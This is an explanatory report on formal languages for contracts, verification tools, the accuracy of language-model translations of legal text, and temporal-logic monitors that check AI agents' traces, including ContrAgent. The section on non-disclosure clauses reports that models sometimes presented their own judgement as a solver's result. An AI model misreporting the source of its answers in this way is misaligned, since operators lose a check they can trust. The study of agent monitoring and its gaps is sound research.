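The definition of a delivery includes quantity and quality, so 400 kg of beef, or beef of a lower grade, does not count as one. The program cannot check the beef itself, so somebody at the warehouse has to report the event correctly.

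The two basic duties come next. The debtor is listed first in the brackets, and `true` in the third position means the duty has no further condition.

```
Deliver : O(seller, buyer, true, happensBefore(delivered, 15 June))
Pay     : O(buyer, seller, true, happensBefore(paid, 1 June))
```

The late fee is a duty that exists only because the buyer has broken another one. In Symboleo it has a trigger, written to the left of an arrow:

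```
PayLate : violates(Pay) → O(buyer, seller, true, happens(paidLate))
```

A trigger brings a duty into existence, while an antecedent puts an existing duty into effect. The difference matters when a duty recurs, as when a seller must fill every order until the buyer has ordered 100,000 kg in total. Each order triggers a new duty to deliver, and the antecedent of each duty is that the total is still below the limit.

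Logicians call a duty like PayLate a contrary-to-duty obligation. It is awkward for logics that describe what ought to be the case, because the buyer ought never to be in the position in which the fee is due. Symboleo treats the breach as one more event in the life of the contract. Its rules have this general form:

```
happens(e, t) and (e within X)  →  initiates(e, Y) and terminates(e, X)
```

If event *e* happens while state *X* holds, *e* ends *X* and begins *Y*. When 1 June comes without payment, Pay moves from "in effect" to "violated", which creates PayLate. Pay stays violated even if the buyer later pays the full $10,500. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) formalizes obligations in a different logic of action, the situation calculus, partly so that software can reason about legal contracts.

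The remaining sentences of the clause give the parties powers. The party that holds the power now stands first:

```
Suspend   : violates(Pay) → P(seller, buyer, true, suspends(Deliver))
Resume    : happensWithin(paidLate, suspension(Deliver))
            → P(buyer, seller, true, resumes(Deliver))
Terminate : not happensBefore(delivered, 25 June)
            → P(buyer, seller, true, terminates(self))
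```

| Term | What creates it | What fulfils or uses it | What violates or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The contract takes effect | The beef arrives before 15 June | 15 June comes without the beef |
| Pay | The contract takes effect | $10,000 arrives before 1 June | 1 June comes without the money |
| PayLate | The buyer violates Pay | $10,500 arrives | Nothing, since it has no deadline |
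| Suspend | The buyer violates Pay | The seller suspends delivery | The seller delivers anyway |
| Resume | The buyer pays $10,500 during a suspension | The buyer puts Deliver back into effect | The contract ends |
| Terminate | 25 June comes without the beef | The buyer ends the contract | The contract ends |

A delivery on 20 June violates Deliver but gives the buyer no right to terminate. Symboleo's use of "discharged" differs from that in older work on commitments, where a debtor "discharges" a commitment by doing what it promised. In Symboleo, this is called fulfilment, and an obligation is "discharged" when it lapses because its antecedent can no longer come true. If delivery were conditional on payment before 1 June, a missed payment would discharge the seller's obligation to deliver.

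Writing the clause this way exposes two gaps in the English. It sets no date by which the buyer must pay the late fee, so PayLate can stay open forever, like the promise to book a room. More seriously, if the buyer does not pay and the seller suspends delivery, no beef will have arrived by 25 June, and the termination clause will give the buyer the right to terminate because of a delay that its own default caused. The parties almost certainly do not want that, but the formula follows the English exactly. The drafter would have to add that days of suspension do not count.

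### Contracts that hold the money

A Symboleo specification describes what the parties owe but does not transfer money or goods. Crafa, Laneve and Sartor (2021), in *Pacta sunt servanda*, designed the language Stipula for contracts that also carry out transfers. A Stipula contract is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) matches the parts of Stipula to legal concepts. For instance, the agreement step at the start of a contract represents what lawyers call the meeting of the minds. It specifies who must accept which terms, and nothing else can happen until they do.

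Permissions depend on the contract's state. In a bike rental, the borrower can accept the offer only after the lender has made one. An action is prohibited if the party has no function to call for it in the current state. To create an obligation, the programmer schedules an event for the deadline. If the contract is still in the state that means "not yet done" at that time, the program carries out the penalty.

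Stipula also separates information from assets. A copy of a message can go to several people, but a payment must leave the sender's account when it enters another. The language therefore has two arrows, → for sending information and ⊸ for moving an asset. The borrower's acceptance in the bike rental looks roughly like this, with some of the syntax put into English:

```
in state Proposal, Borrower may accept [payment] if payment == cost:
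    payment ⊸ wallet
    use_code → Borrower
    after rent_time, if still in state Using: wallet ⊸ Lender, go to End
    go to Using
```

The borrower pays exactly the agreed cost into a wallet that the contract controls and receives a code for using the bike. The lender gets the money when the borrower ends the rental or the time runs out, whichever comes first. Until then, neither has to trust the other with the money.

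Singh would call this regimentation, since a party cannot take a forbidden step inside the program. But the program does not control what the parties do outside it. A borrower can damage the bike and, unless it has a lock that works with the code, keep it after the rental ends. Crafa and colleagues suggest that the agreement can include an authority as a further party, which monitors duties such as careful use and handles disputes.

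### Rules with exceptions

Statutes and long contracts often state a general rule and put its exceptions several pages later. A programmer who translates them into ordinary "if" statements has to merge the rule and its exceptions, after which it is hard to compare the code with the text. Catala, a language that researchers in France created for tax and benefit law, keeps them apart. The programmer writes each piece of code next to the legal provision it implements and marks it as a rule or as an exception to a rule. A definition in Catala's underlying logic has the form

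```
⟨ exception 1, ..., exception n | condition : result ⟩
```

The program checks the exceptions before the general rule. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's result. If none applies, it uses the general rule's result, provided the rule's condition holds. If more than one applies, it reports a conflict.

Suppose the beef contract sets a late fee of 5 per cent, with two exceptions: the fee is 2 per cent for new customers, and it is waived if the buyer's bank had an outage. A new customer whose bank was down meets both exceptions. Ordinary code would apply whichever exception the programmer tested for first. Catala stops with an error, and the drafter has to decide which exception takes priority.

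Catala computes a result, such as a fee or an entitlement, from a set of facts. It has no built-in way to represent a party that owes something by a deadline, and *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (Hähnle, Laneve and Veschetti, 2025) points out that it does not address the verification of contracts. L4, a language developed at Singapore Management University, covers duties as well as definitions. Each duty names a party, an action and a deadline, then gives what happens if the party performs (after the keyword HENCE) and what happens if it does not (after LEST). The late fee would come after LEST, inside the duty to pay. Symboleo puts the fee on a separate line that refers back to Pay. This makes it easier for one breach to have several consequences, as the missed payment does here, but a single duty is easier to follow to its end in L4.

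### What can be proved before anyone signs

Once a contract is in a formal language, the parties can test it like any other program. Symboleo's conformance checker takes a list of dated events and computes the resulting state of every obligation and power. The parties can then compare those states with what they expected. Parvizimosaed and colleagues ran six such scenarios on the meat sale, including a late delivery and a breach of confidentiality, and all six produced the expected results.

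Tests cover only the cases that somebody thinks of. A model checker explores every possible run of a simplified, finite version of the contract. If a property fails, it prints a run that breaks it. Parvizimosaed and colleagues checked eleven formulas on the meat sale, each in under a second on a laptop, and two of the failures or warnings that came back would matter to any seller:

- The contract may never end. If the buyer does not pay, the seller suspends delivery and the time for late payment runs out, nobody can resume delivery and the contract stays open for good.
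- The buyer can get the meat for nothing. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays neither the price nor the fee, the contract ends, because no obligation is still active.

The checker also found that delivery may come before payment, because the contract doesn't link the two. A seller who wants to be paid first can make fulfilment of Pay the antecedent of Deliver. A real seller would sue over the free meat, but the formal contract has no term for that.

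A model checker can also look for conflicting duties. The drafter has to say which duties are incompatible, because the program does not know that a shop cannot both open and stay closed on Sunday. It can then check whether two such duties, N1 and N2, are ever in force together:

```
G not (active(N1) and active(N2))
```

Here G means "at every moment of every run". Two clauses that look contradictory may pass this test if their triggers never occur at the same time. Parvizimosaed and colleagues print a stricter formula, which also requires one of the two duties to be active at all times.

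These results hold for the model that the checker explores, which may differ from the contract. In the published model of the meat sale, the buyer can terminate as soon as delivery is late, although both the English text and the Symboleo specification allow ten days' grace. The model also stops the delivery clock during a suspension, while the specification counts the ten days from a fixed date. Checking this model would therefore not reveal the flaw in the termination clause described above.

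Hähnle and colleagues used a different technique for Stipula. Their software translates a contract into Java and adds annotations that state what must be true before and after each step. A tool called KeY then tries to prove that the program satisfies the annotations. KeY represents an amount as a symbol rather than a particular number, so one proof covers every amount.

One of their four test contracts lets a farm store flour that a client can buy over the course of a year. The annotations require that no step creates or destroys flour:

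```
Farm.flour + Client.flour + Deposit.flour = constant
```

Another contract governs a software licence. The licence cannot be divided, so exactly one party, or the contract itself, must own it at any time. The licensor places the licence in the contract, and the licensee pays the price into it and starts a trial. If the licensee decides to buy, the licence goes to the licensee and the money to the licensor. If the trial runs out first, each party gets back what it put in. KeY proved the main path through each contract automatically, taking about 0.7 seconds for the licence contract and 2.1 seconds for the slowest, which governs a bet.

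A contract can conserve every asset and still lock some of them up forever. If the programmer had forgotten the event that ends the trial, a licensee who did nothing would leave both the price and the licence stuck in the contract, and the totals would still add up. *Liquidity analysis in resource-aware programming* (Laneve, 2023) treats this as a separate property, calling a program liquid if it does not freeze any resource forever. Another tool for Stipula checks whether each clause can ever be reached. The KeY translation proves that loops end, but it is not a general test for deadlock or conflicting duties.

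The method also simplifies the contracts. KeY checks the cases where a timed event does and does not occur, without calculating actual times. In the flour contract, the proof assumes that the client buys the same amount in every round. The client and the farm have to take turns because the method works only if the contract's cycles share no state. The software does not yet check this condition.

The software derives the annotations from the contract. Hähnle and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only that the Java version is faithful to Stipula's rules, not that the contract is correct by an independent standard. A contract that sent the refund to the wrong party would presumably pass. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to specify separately who should get the refund and add that as a condition for KeY to prove.

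### From specification to monitor

To track whether a contract is being kept, the parties need a monitor. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate monitors from Symboleo specifications. Its example is a contract between a buyer of electricity and a "prosumer", someone who both produces and consumes it. Much like the beef contract, this one has a late fee, a right to suspend performance and a right to terminate.

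An expert first writes a general template by hand, in English and in Symboleo. In the template the prosumer must supply a certain amount of power, and the formal version says only that this event happens:

```
O(prosumer, buyer, true, happens(powerSupplied))
```

To add a deadline, the user clicks on a slot in the English sentence and builds a phrase from a menu, for example "within 2 weeks of" followed by an event such as payment. The tool then replaces `happens` in the formula with a condition that includes the deadline. The menu allows only certain patterns, so each phrase has a predictable translation and the tool needs no language model. Meloche, Amyot and Mylopoulos, in *Towards Legal Contract Formalization with Controlled Natural Language Templates*, took the patterns from 109 real contracts.

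The specification then goes to a web editor, which marks errors and suggests corrections. Once it finds no more errors, the editor generates a monitor in JavaScript for Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform. The generated files define the contract's assets, roles, events and obligations. When the monitor receives notice of a payment, it marks the obligation to pay as fulfilled. If the deadline passes without a payment, it marks the obligation as violated and creates any obligations and powers that depend on the violation. The blockchain keeps a record of these events, which the parties cannot easily alter.

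Meloche and colleagues compared the original template with nine variants. The specifications were about 41 lines long and the monitors about 618, not counting a shared library of some 3,000 lines. Adding "before March 31, 2024" to a clause affected about 2.5 per cent of the generated code. A deadline that depended on another event, such as "within 2 weeks of Buyer paying Prosumer", affected about 7 per cent, spread over several files. Making such changes by hand would be slow and error-prone, so the tool probably saves effort. But the comparison covers one template, counts only lines of code, and does not test whether the monitors' verdicts are correct.

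An editor also cannot check whether a valid formula has the intended meaning. For example, the 2023 paper on the patterns translates "The Seller shall deliver the goods to the Buyer" into an obligation that lists the buyer first, which in Symboleo means that the buyer owes the delivery. The syntax is correct because both parties are valid roles. The paper has them in the right order elsewhere, and a reader who knows the language will notice the mistake at once, but a monitor built from that line would attribute a missing delivery to the wrong party.

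The menu also limits users to simple events, without negation or "and", and does not let them make a duty depend on a continuing condition such as a voltage outside its permitted range. The template's own termination clause depends on voltage, so an expert has to write that part by hand. Adding a deadline can break a property that the original template had. The model checker is still a separate tool, so the user has to run it again after adding a deadline before relying on the earlier result.

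## How well do language models translate agreements into formal terms?

A menu of fixed phrases gives predictable formulas but covers few of the sentences that people and agents write. A language model can attempt any sentence but may get it wrong. The beef contract illustrates the main ways a translation can fail. A formula with a missing bracket is invalid. A formula that requires the buyer to deliver is valid but misstates the text. The flaw that lets a defaulting buyer terminate is harder to catch, because the translation is correct but the text misstates what the parties wanted.

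Published accuracy figures do not always separate these failures. Some measure only whether the output is valid, so a model can get a perfect score and still produce wrong formulas.

### From invalid code to missing clauses

In 2024, language models had little information about Symboleo, a formal language for contracts. In *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, Zitouni, Anda and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate a four-clause contract into Symboleo. The contract was for the sale of a computer, with a deposit, a final payment and a choice of remedies for late delivery. They tried 38 prompts that combined the language's grammar, an explanation of its main concepts, up to three worked examples and an emotional appeal about the writer's dream career. They checked each result by hand for 16 types of error.

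| Severity | Weight per error | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | Misclassified elements, such as a role defined as an asset; missing elements; elements from outside the contract; missing conditions; missing calculations; an entity with no attributes; items in the wrong section |
| Medium | 3 | Wrong data types; constructs the grammar forbids; misused environment variables; wrong logic; wrong calculations; unnecessary details; single missing attributes |
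| Low | 2 | Small syntax errors; missing parameters |

Misused environment variables, forbidden constructs and small syntax errors together made up 49 per cent of errors. An environment variable holds a value that is unknown until the contract runs, such as the amount a customer pays.

The weighted errors in a specification totaled 149 to 199 without worked examples and 8 to 64 with at least one. Supplying the grammar alone helped little, because GPT-4o wrote more elaborate code and made more mistakes in it. GPT-4o also copied gaps in its examples. When the prompt included a meat sale with no environment variables, it tended to leave them out of the computer sale too. The emotional appeal in the prompt made no significant difference. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They rest on one short contract, the researchers did not run the output through Symboleo's own tools, and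 repeating a prompt could change its score by 8 points.

Invalid syntax is less of a problem in a language that is common in models' training data. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) had four models of the same generation turn five legal texts into smart contracts in Solidity, a widely used blockchain language. They allowed up to three attempts per contract, and all 20 programs had valid syntax.

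To find out whether the programs also followed the texts, they modelled each text and each program as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. Tracing every possible movement gives a list of the sequences of events that a contract allows. Two lawyers checked the models of the legal texts. If *R* is the set of sequences in the legal text and *Q* the set in the program, the program's "fitness" is

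```
fitness = |R ∩ Q| / |R|
```

A sequence counts as shared only if the program has matching events in the same order and leaves the parties with the same obligations and powers.

| Legal text | Obligations / powers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 3 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza delivery | 3 / 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Meat sale | 3 / 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
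| Digital currency terms | 0 / 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy supply | 3 / 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best on the only text that grants no powers. The digital currency terms, for example, let the issuer suspend the service at any time, but only Claude's program included a way to do so. Every sequence in the lawyers' model ends with a suspension, so this one omission gave the other three programs a score of zero. That score exaggerates how bad they were, since everything Gemini's program did was in the legal text. The omission still matters, because an issuer would most want to be able to suspend the service in an emergency. Llama's program also let ordinary users take actions that the text reserves for the issuer.

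### Fixing the form before the model writes

A developer can prevent invalid field names by giving the model a template to fill in. *AI4Contracts* (Mridul, Sloyan and colleagues, 2025) describes CDMizer, a system that does this for derivatives and produces files for the Common Domain Model. Ordinary code builds a template with valid field names for each type of contract, and a language model fills it in one small part at a time. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the whole file without a template, only 47 to 65 per cent of its field names existed in the official schema, depending on the type of contract. Showing it relevant examples raised this to between 80 and 94 per cent.

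A valid field can still hold the wrong content, so a language model also compared each file with the contract. It counted the details that the file captured (*C*), those it missed (*U*) and any extraneous ones (*E*), and the researchers combined the counts:

```
coverage = 100 × C / (C + 0.3 U + 0.1 E)
```

CDMizer's best average score was 91.4. But the scoring formula weights a missed detail less than a third as heavily as a captured one, so a file that captured 76 details out of 100 and added nothing would also score 91. Mridul and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings, partly because the test contracts contained irrelevant details. A language model had written all 30 of these contracts from finished Common Domain Model files, which probably made them easier to translate back than real contracts.

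A template only works if somebody has already designed the formal language. In *Doc2Spec*, Xia, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model design it. Their system collects the rules in a technical document and lists the kinds of things and properties they mention. It adds a new term only when the existing ones cannot express a rule. The resulting grammar constrains the translation so that the same idea gets the same name throughout.

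The researchers tested this on seven documents, including three standards for digital tokens, mostly with the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. With the grammar, 71 per cent of the formal rules were correct and the system captured 74 per cent of the rules in the documents. Without it, the figures were 44 and 63 per cent. The researchers also used the rules to look for 159 known violations in 40 smart contracts. The rules written with the grammar helped find 120 violations, with 51 false alarms, while those written without it produced more than 300 false alarms. A tool with a grammar handwritten by experts found 157 violations, with one false alarm.

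Doc2Spec sensibly uses placeholders for some details that the source text leaves open. For example, one token standard requires a transfer to fail unless the account holder has authorized the sender "via some mechanism", and the formal rule leaves the mechanism unspecified. However, Doc2Spec's grammar cannot express conditions about time, so it could not represent a promise with a deadline. Restricting what the parties may write also helps. In ContractSim, an experiment with agents that make agreements, the agreements used a narrow vocabulary and the parser interpreted all of them correctly.

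### Assumptions that nobody agreed to

Real contracts leave much unsaid, and a model may fill the gaps without telling anyone. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested five models on clauses from non-disclosure agreements. Each test item paired a clause with a statement, and the system had to decide whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it, or did neither. The model translated both into first-order logic, a general-purpose logic with terms for "all" and "some". Z3, a program known as a solver, then searched for a situation that made a given set of formulas true:

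```
clause and not statement : impossible  →  the clause implies the statement
clause and statement     : impossible  →  the clause contradicts it
otherwise                              →  neither
```

| Model | Correct verdicts | Code still invalid after three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 23.6% |
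| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48 per cent. All of Claude's code eventually ran, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, so checking that the code was valid would have caught none of these errors. Some of the verdicts are debatable, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the items before a logician settled the rest.

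Models made a common mistake of inventing premises. For example, one clause said only that a party must return materials on request. When asked whether the recipient could keep some information afterwards, a model invented permissions and duties that would supposedly outlast the contract.

The researchers also asked the models to work out the solver's answer themselves. Claude's accuracy rose to 83 per cent, but all five models sometimes presented their own judgement as the solver's result when Z3 returned "neither". This happened in 15.3 per cent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 per cent excluding Qwen's invalid code. An operator who wants a mechanical check therefore has to run the solver, even if the model's informal answer is more often right.

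Any lawyer would supply some of the missing premises. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 items by strict logic, 89 moved from "implied" or "contradicted" to "neither". For instance, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict and letting a lawyer accept or reject them.

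None of these percentages measures how accurate language models are in general. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers define the task and score results differently, and that errors in the common benchmarks make small differences between scores hard to interpret. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. A party to an agreement needs some way to test the translation of that agreement, usually without a correct version to compare it with.

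### Translating the formula back

One such test is to translate the formula back into prose. In Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model turns a rule into a formula. A fresh call to the model, given only the formula, translates it into English. Another fresh call turns that English into a second formula, and a solver looks for a situation where the two formulas differ. If it finds one, at least one of the three steps has changed the meaning.

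The researchers ran this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first the two formulas matched for 44.7 to 67.1 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The model then identified the earliest faulty step, and the system redid the work from there, up to three times, which raised the share of matches to between 79 and 86 per cent. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always chose the first one, largely because it was instructed to check that step first. When Claude looked for the faulty step in GPT-5.2's translations instead, the formulas matched for 91 per cent of the traffic rules and 95 per cent of the wildlife rules.

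A match does not prove that the translation is right. Suppose a model translates the promise to book a room and drops the condition that the guest list must arrive by Thursday noon. The English version made from that formula will lack the deadline, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match. To detect such losses, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. Among pairs whose formulas matched, it classified about 16 per cent as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 29 per cent among pairs whose formulas did not match. The small model makes mistakes on legal text, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a match is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

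Repair failed for 26 rules. Some needed a concept that the prepared vocabulary lacked, and others had nested "and" and "or" conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else. Exceptions also caused trouble because the English version tended to restate them as positive rules, which reversed their meaning in the second formula. Contracts are full of such clauses, so the test would probably raise many alarms on them.

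*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks translations with fixed linguistic rules and a solver instead of asking a model to judge them. The rules derive the possible readings of the original sentence, and the solver checks whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. Because this method compares the formula with the original sentence, it could catch the missing Thursday deadline. It works only on sentences that its rules can analyse, and it reports an incomplete analysis separately from a wrong translation.

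### Nine translations of the same law

Another test is to have several models translate the same text independently and look for disagreements. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, gave ten provisions of EU law to nine models. Each model turned each provision into a tree, with facts at the ends of the branches, "and", "or" and "not" at the forks, and the legal result at the root. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the parts of different trees that expressed the same concept, even when the wording differed. Finally, a solver listed the smallest combinations of facts for which two trees gave different results.

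An invented provision illustrates the method. It allows an organisation to keep personal data if the organisation has a legal basis and no ground for deleting the data applies. The provision lists two grounds for deletion, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, with neither "and" nor "or" between them.

```
A:  may keep = basis and not (expired or requested)
B:  may keep = basis and not (expired and requested)

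A and B differ when:  basis and exactly one of (expired, requested)
```

A language model can turn this into a story that people can understand without reading a formula. Suppose a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Under A, the hospital may no longer keep the records, while under B it may.

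The most striking real case is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions or certain other traits. A carve-out says that the ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether police use is exempt by itself or has to meet the earlier condition as well. Let L mean that a system labels or filters lawfully acquired data, and P that it categorizes data for the police. Slightly simplified, two of the models wrote:

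```
Claude Opus 4.6:  exempt = L and P
Gemini 3.1 Pro:   exempt = L or P
```

The formulas give different results when exactly one of L and P is true. In the story built from this, a fictional company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, so P is true and L is false. The ban applies under Claude's formula but not under Gemini's. Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 matched Claude, while GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 matched Gemini. The ninth model's tree did not contain this fork.

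Human readers are divided too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Even without the tie, a vote among the models would not have settled the matter. The method helps by directing a lawyer to the exact question. Vernie and Grabmair describe the split as being about whether the data must be lawfully acquired, but the story omits how the police obtained theirs, so a lawyer would have to ask.

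Across the ten provisions, 304 pairs of trees had enough in common for a useful comparison, and about half of these pairs gave different results for at least one set of facts. Even among the pairs that shared the most structure, only 42 per cent were equivalent. A single pair could differ on as many as 58,283 combinations of facts, so the software grouped the combinations by cause and picked out 148 for the ten provisions together.

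Some disagreements are mistakes by one model. EU consumer law has special rules for contract terms that the customer had no chance to negotiate. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and could not prove that it had been open to negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct. A story about a gym contract revealed the difference.

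The comparison missed an error in the same example. Kimi and GLM-5.1 both defined a non-negotiated term as one drafted in advance, but the law gives advance drafting only as one case of such a term. When two models make the same mistake, their formulas agree, so the solver finds no difference. The matching step can also fail, because Claude may not recognize that two differently worded branches mean the same thing.

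Different language models probably often make the same mistakes. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models tried to identify a missing clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts. They were right 87 per cent of the time, but all six failed on the same five contracts. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all six failing on even one contract would have been less than one in a thousand. Choosing a clause is a different task from writing a formula, and a few of the questions may have been faulty. But the result is a good reason not to treat matching translations from six models as independent confirmations.

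Getting the same answer in one case is even weaker evidence. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that two formulas with different meanings can lead a solver to the same verdict. In the hospital example, A and B both forbid keeping the records if the retention period has expired and the patient has asked for erasure. Only comparing A and B over all combinations of facts reveals that they differ.

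### Putting edge cases to the parties

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between models' translations as a sign that a requirement has more than one plausible reading, and uses the solver's counterexample to clarify the wording. This works when at least one model resolves the ambiguity differently from the others.

Comparing translations or translating them back into English does not help with the termination clause in the beef contract, because the fault is in the English. Nine perfect translations of the clause would agree with one another, and each would translate back to the same sentence. The parties could find the fault only by considering a specific case, such as whether a buyer who never paid may terminate because the seller suspended delivery. If both parties say no, they know they have to change the English as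 well as the formula.

Software testers have a method that could be adapted to find such cases. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write conditions that accept every correct output of a program and reject every wrong one. They checked these conditions with 603 handwritten tests and another 1,662 that they generated, partly by making small changes to the programs and recording the resulting wrong outputs. The generated tests exposed faulty conditions that had passed the handwritten ones, and no model got all 40 tasks right.

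Some conditions were too strict and others too weak. For example, a condition for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require the answer to be at least zero. It would then reject −2, the correct answer for the list −5, −2 and −10. In a monitor, a condition that is too strict would report a breach by a debtor that had kept its promise, and one that is too weak would miss a real breach. Test cases therefore need to include both conduct that the parties would accept and conduct that they would not.

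For the room booking, a program could change "before noon" to "by noon" in the formula, find a case where the two versions give different results, and ask the organiser whether a guest list that arrives at exactly noon is on time. The method can only vary what is already in the formula, so it would not by itself reveal that the booking's hours are missing.

The questions also have to be few and accurate. Vernie and Grabmair's 148 cases work out to about 15 per provision, which is reasonable for a statute but too many to ask in a room. They did not check whether Claude's stories matched the combinations of facts behind them, and a wrong story could lead someone to answer a different question from the one intended. Even a correct answer gives limited assurance, because a faulty formula can produce the right result in the one case the parties see.

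## How is a formal term checked against what the agent did?

Once the parties have accepted a formula, a monitor can compare it with the agent's trace. Each record in the trace passes or fails each of a set of simple tests, such as whether it is a confirmed booking for Friday. The formula specifies the order in which records that pass these tests must occur. After each new record, the monitor reports the term as satisfied or broken if no later record could change that result, and as open otherwise.

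A common language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977. It originally described runs that never end. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out a version for finite traces in 2013, which suits an agent that does a job and stops. Three of its operators are enough for most promises:

```
G p      p is true at every step from now on ("always")
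F p      p is true now or at some later step ("eventually")
p U q    q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it ("until")
```

### The room promise as a formula

The office agent promised to book a room for Friday if it had the guest list by Thursday noon. Apart from the words "suitable" and "reasonable", the promise is exact enough to encode. The logic orders events but does not measure time, so a clock has to add a record to the trace at each deadline.

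```
list         the guest list arrives
noon         the clock reaches Thursday noon
booked       the booking tool confirms a room for Friday
fridayOver   the clock reaches the end of Friday

((not noon) U list)  →  ((not fridayOver) U booked)
```

In words, if the list arrives before noon on Thursday, the agent books a room before Friday is over. A monitor can check this by rewriting the formula after each record and dropping whatever the trace has already settled. Here the agent keeps its promise:

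| Record | What is left of the formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 16:00: the agent makes the promise | All of it | Open |
| Thu 10:40: the guest list arrives | (not fridayOver) U booked | Open |
| Thu 12:00: the clock reaches noon | (not fridayOver) U booked | Open |
| Thu 15:10: the tool confirms a room | true | Satisfied |

Now suppose that the booking tool returns an error and the agent does not try again:

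| Record | What is left of the formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 15:10: the tool returns an error | (not fridayOver) U booked | Open |
| Fri 24:00: the clock reaches the end of Friday | false | Broken |

The agent may have sent the same booking request in both cases. A monitor that checked only whether the agent called the booking tool would accept both, so the test for `booked` must check the tool's reply.

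If the guest list doesn't arrive until two o'clock on Thursday, the formula reduces to "true" at noon and the monitor reports it as satisfied, although the agent has done nothing. In commitment terminology, the promise has expired. An operator who only counted satisfied terms would overrate an agent whose promises rarely come due.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

If the drafter leaves out the end-of-Friday deadline and writes only `F booked`, the monitor can't report a breach until the trace ends, just as a Cupid commitment without a time limit never counts as broken. While the trace is running, the next record could always be a booking, which would make the formula true. Whoever controls the session could therefore delay the verdict by keeping the session open.

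Promises with "always" have the opposite problem, because the monitor can report them as broken while the agent is still running but can't report them as kept until it has finished. If an agent promises that its payments to a supplier will always be $500 or less, a single payment of $600 breaks the promise for good, but smaller payments don't rule out a larger one later.

A deadline solves the first problem because it gives the breach a definite point in time. Logicians call a requirement a safety property if every violation becomes final at some step of the trace. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) show in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that checking such requirements live finds the same breaches as checking the complete trace later. For duties without a deadline, they add a check at the end of the session.

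### Assumptions and guarantees in ContrAgent

Their system, ContrAgent, splits a contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. The room promise divides naturally:

```
assumption:   (not noon) U list
guarantee:    (not fridayOver) U booked
```

| Verdict | Meaning | In the room example |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption can no longer hold | Noon passes without the list |
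| FAIL | The agent can no longer meet the guarantee, and the assumption has not failed | Friday ends without a booking |
| ACTIVE | Neither of these has happened | The agent has booked, or still has time to |

IDLE distinguishes a promise that never fell due from one the agent kept. During the session, ACTIVE does not show whether the agent has already booked the room. If the promise is still ACTIVE when the session ends, the agent has met the guarantee.

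The tests come from a fixed list and check things such as which tool the agent called, whether an argument or a result matches a pattern, and how many calls the agent has made. Ordinary code evaluates them, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Language models run only beforehand, to turn written policies into formulas, which the software translates back into English for a person to review. In one example, an agent must have approval before it issues a refund and may refund at most $42. If it has approval but proposes $50, the verdict is FAIL.

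This design handles deadlines less well. In ContrAgent's formal model, each step in the trace is an action by the agent, and incoming messages and tool replies do not count as separate steps. A deadline that passes while the agent does nothing therefore adds no step. The software can read timestamps, but to catch an agent that stops acting, an operator would probably have to add a timer or wait for the session to end.

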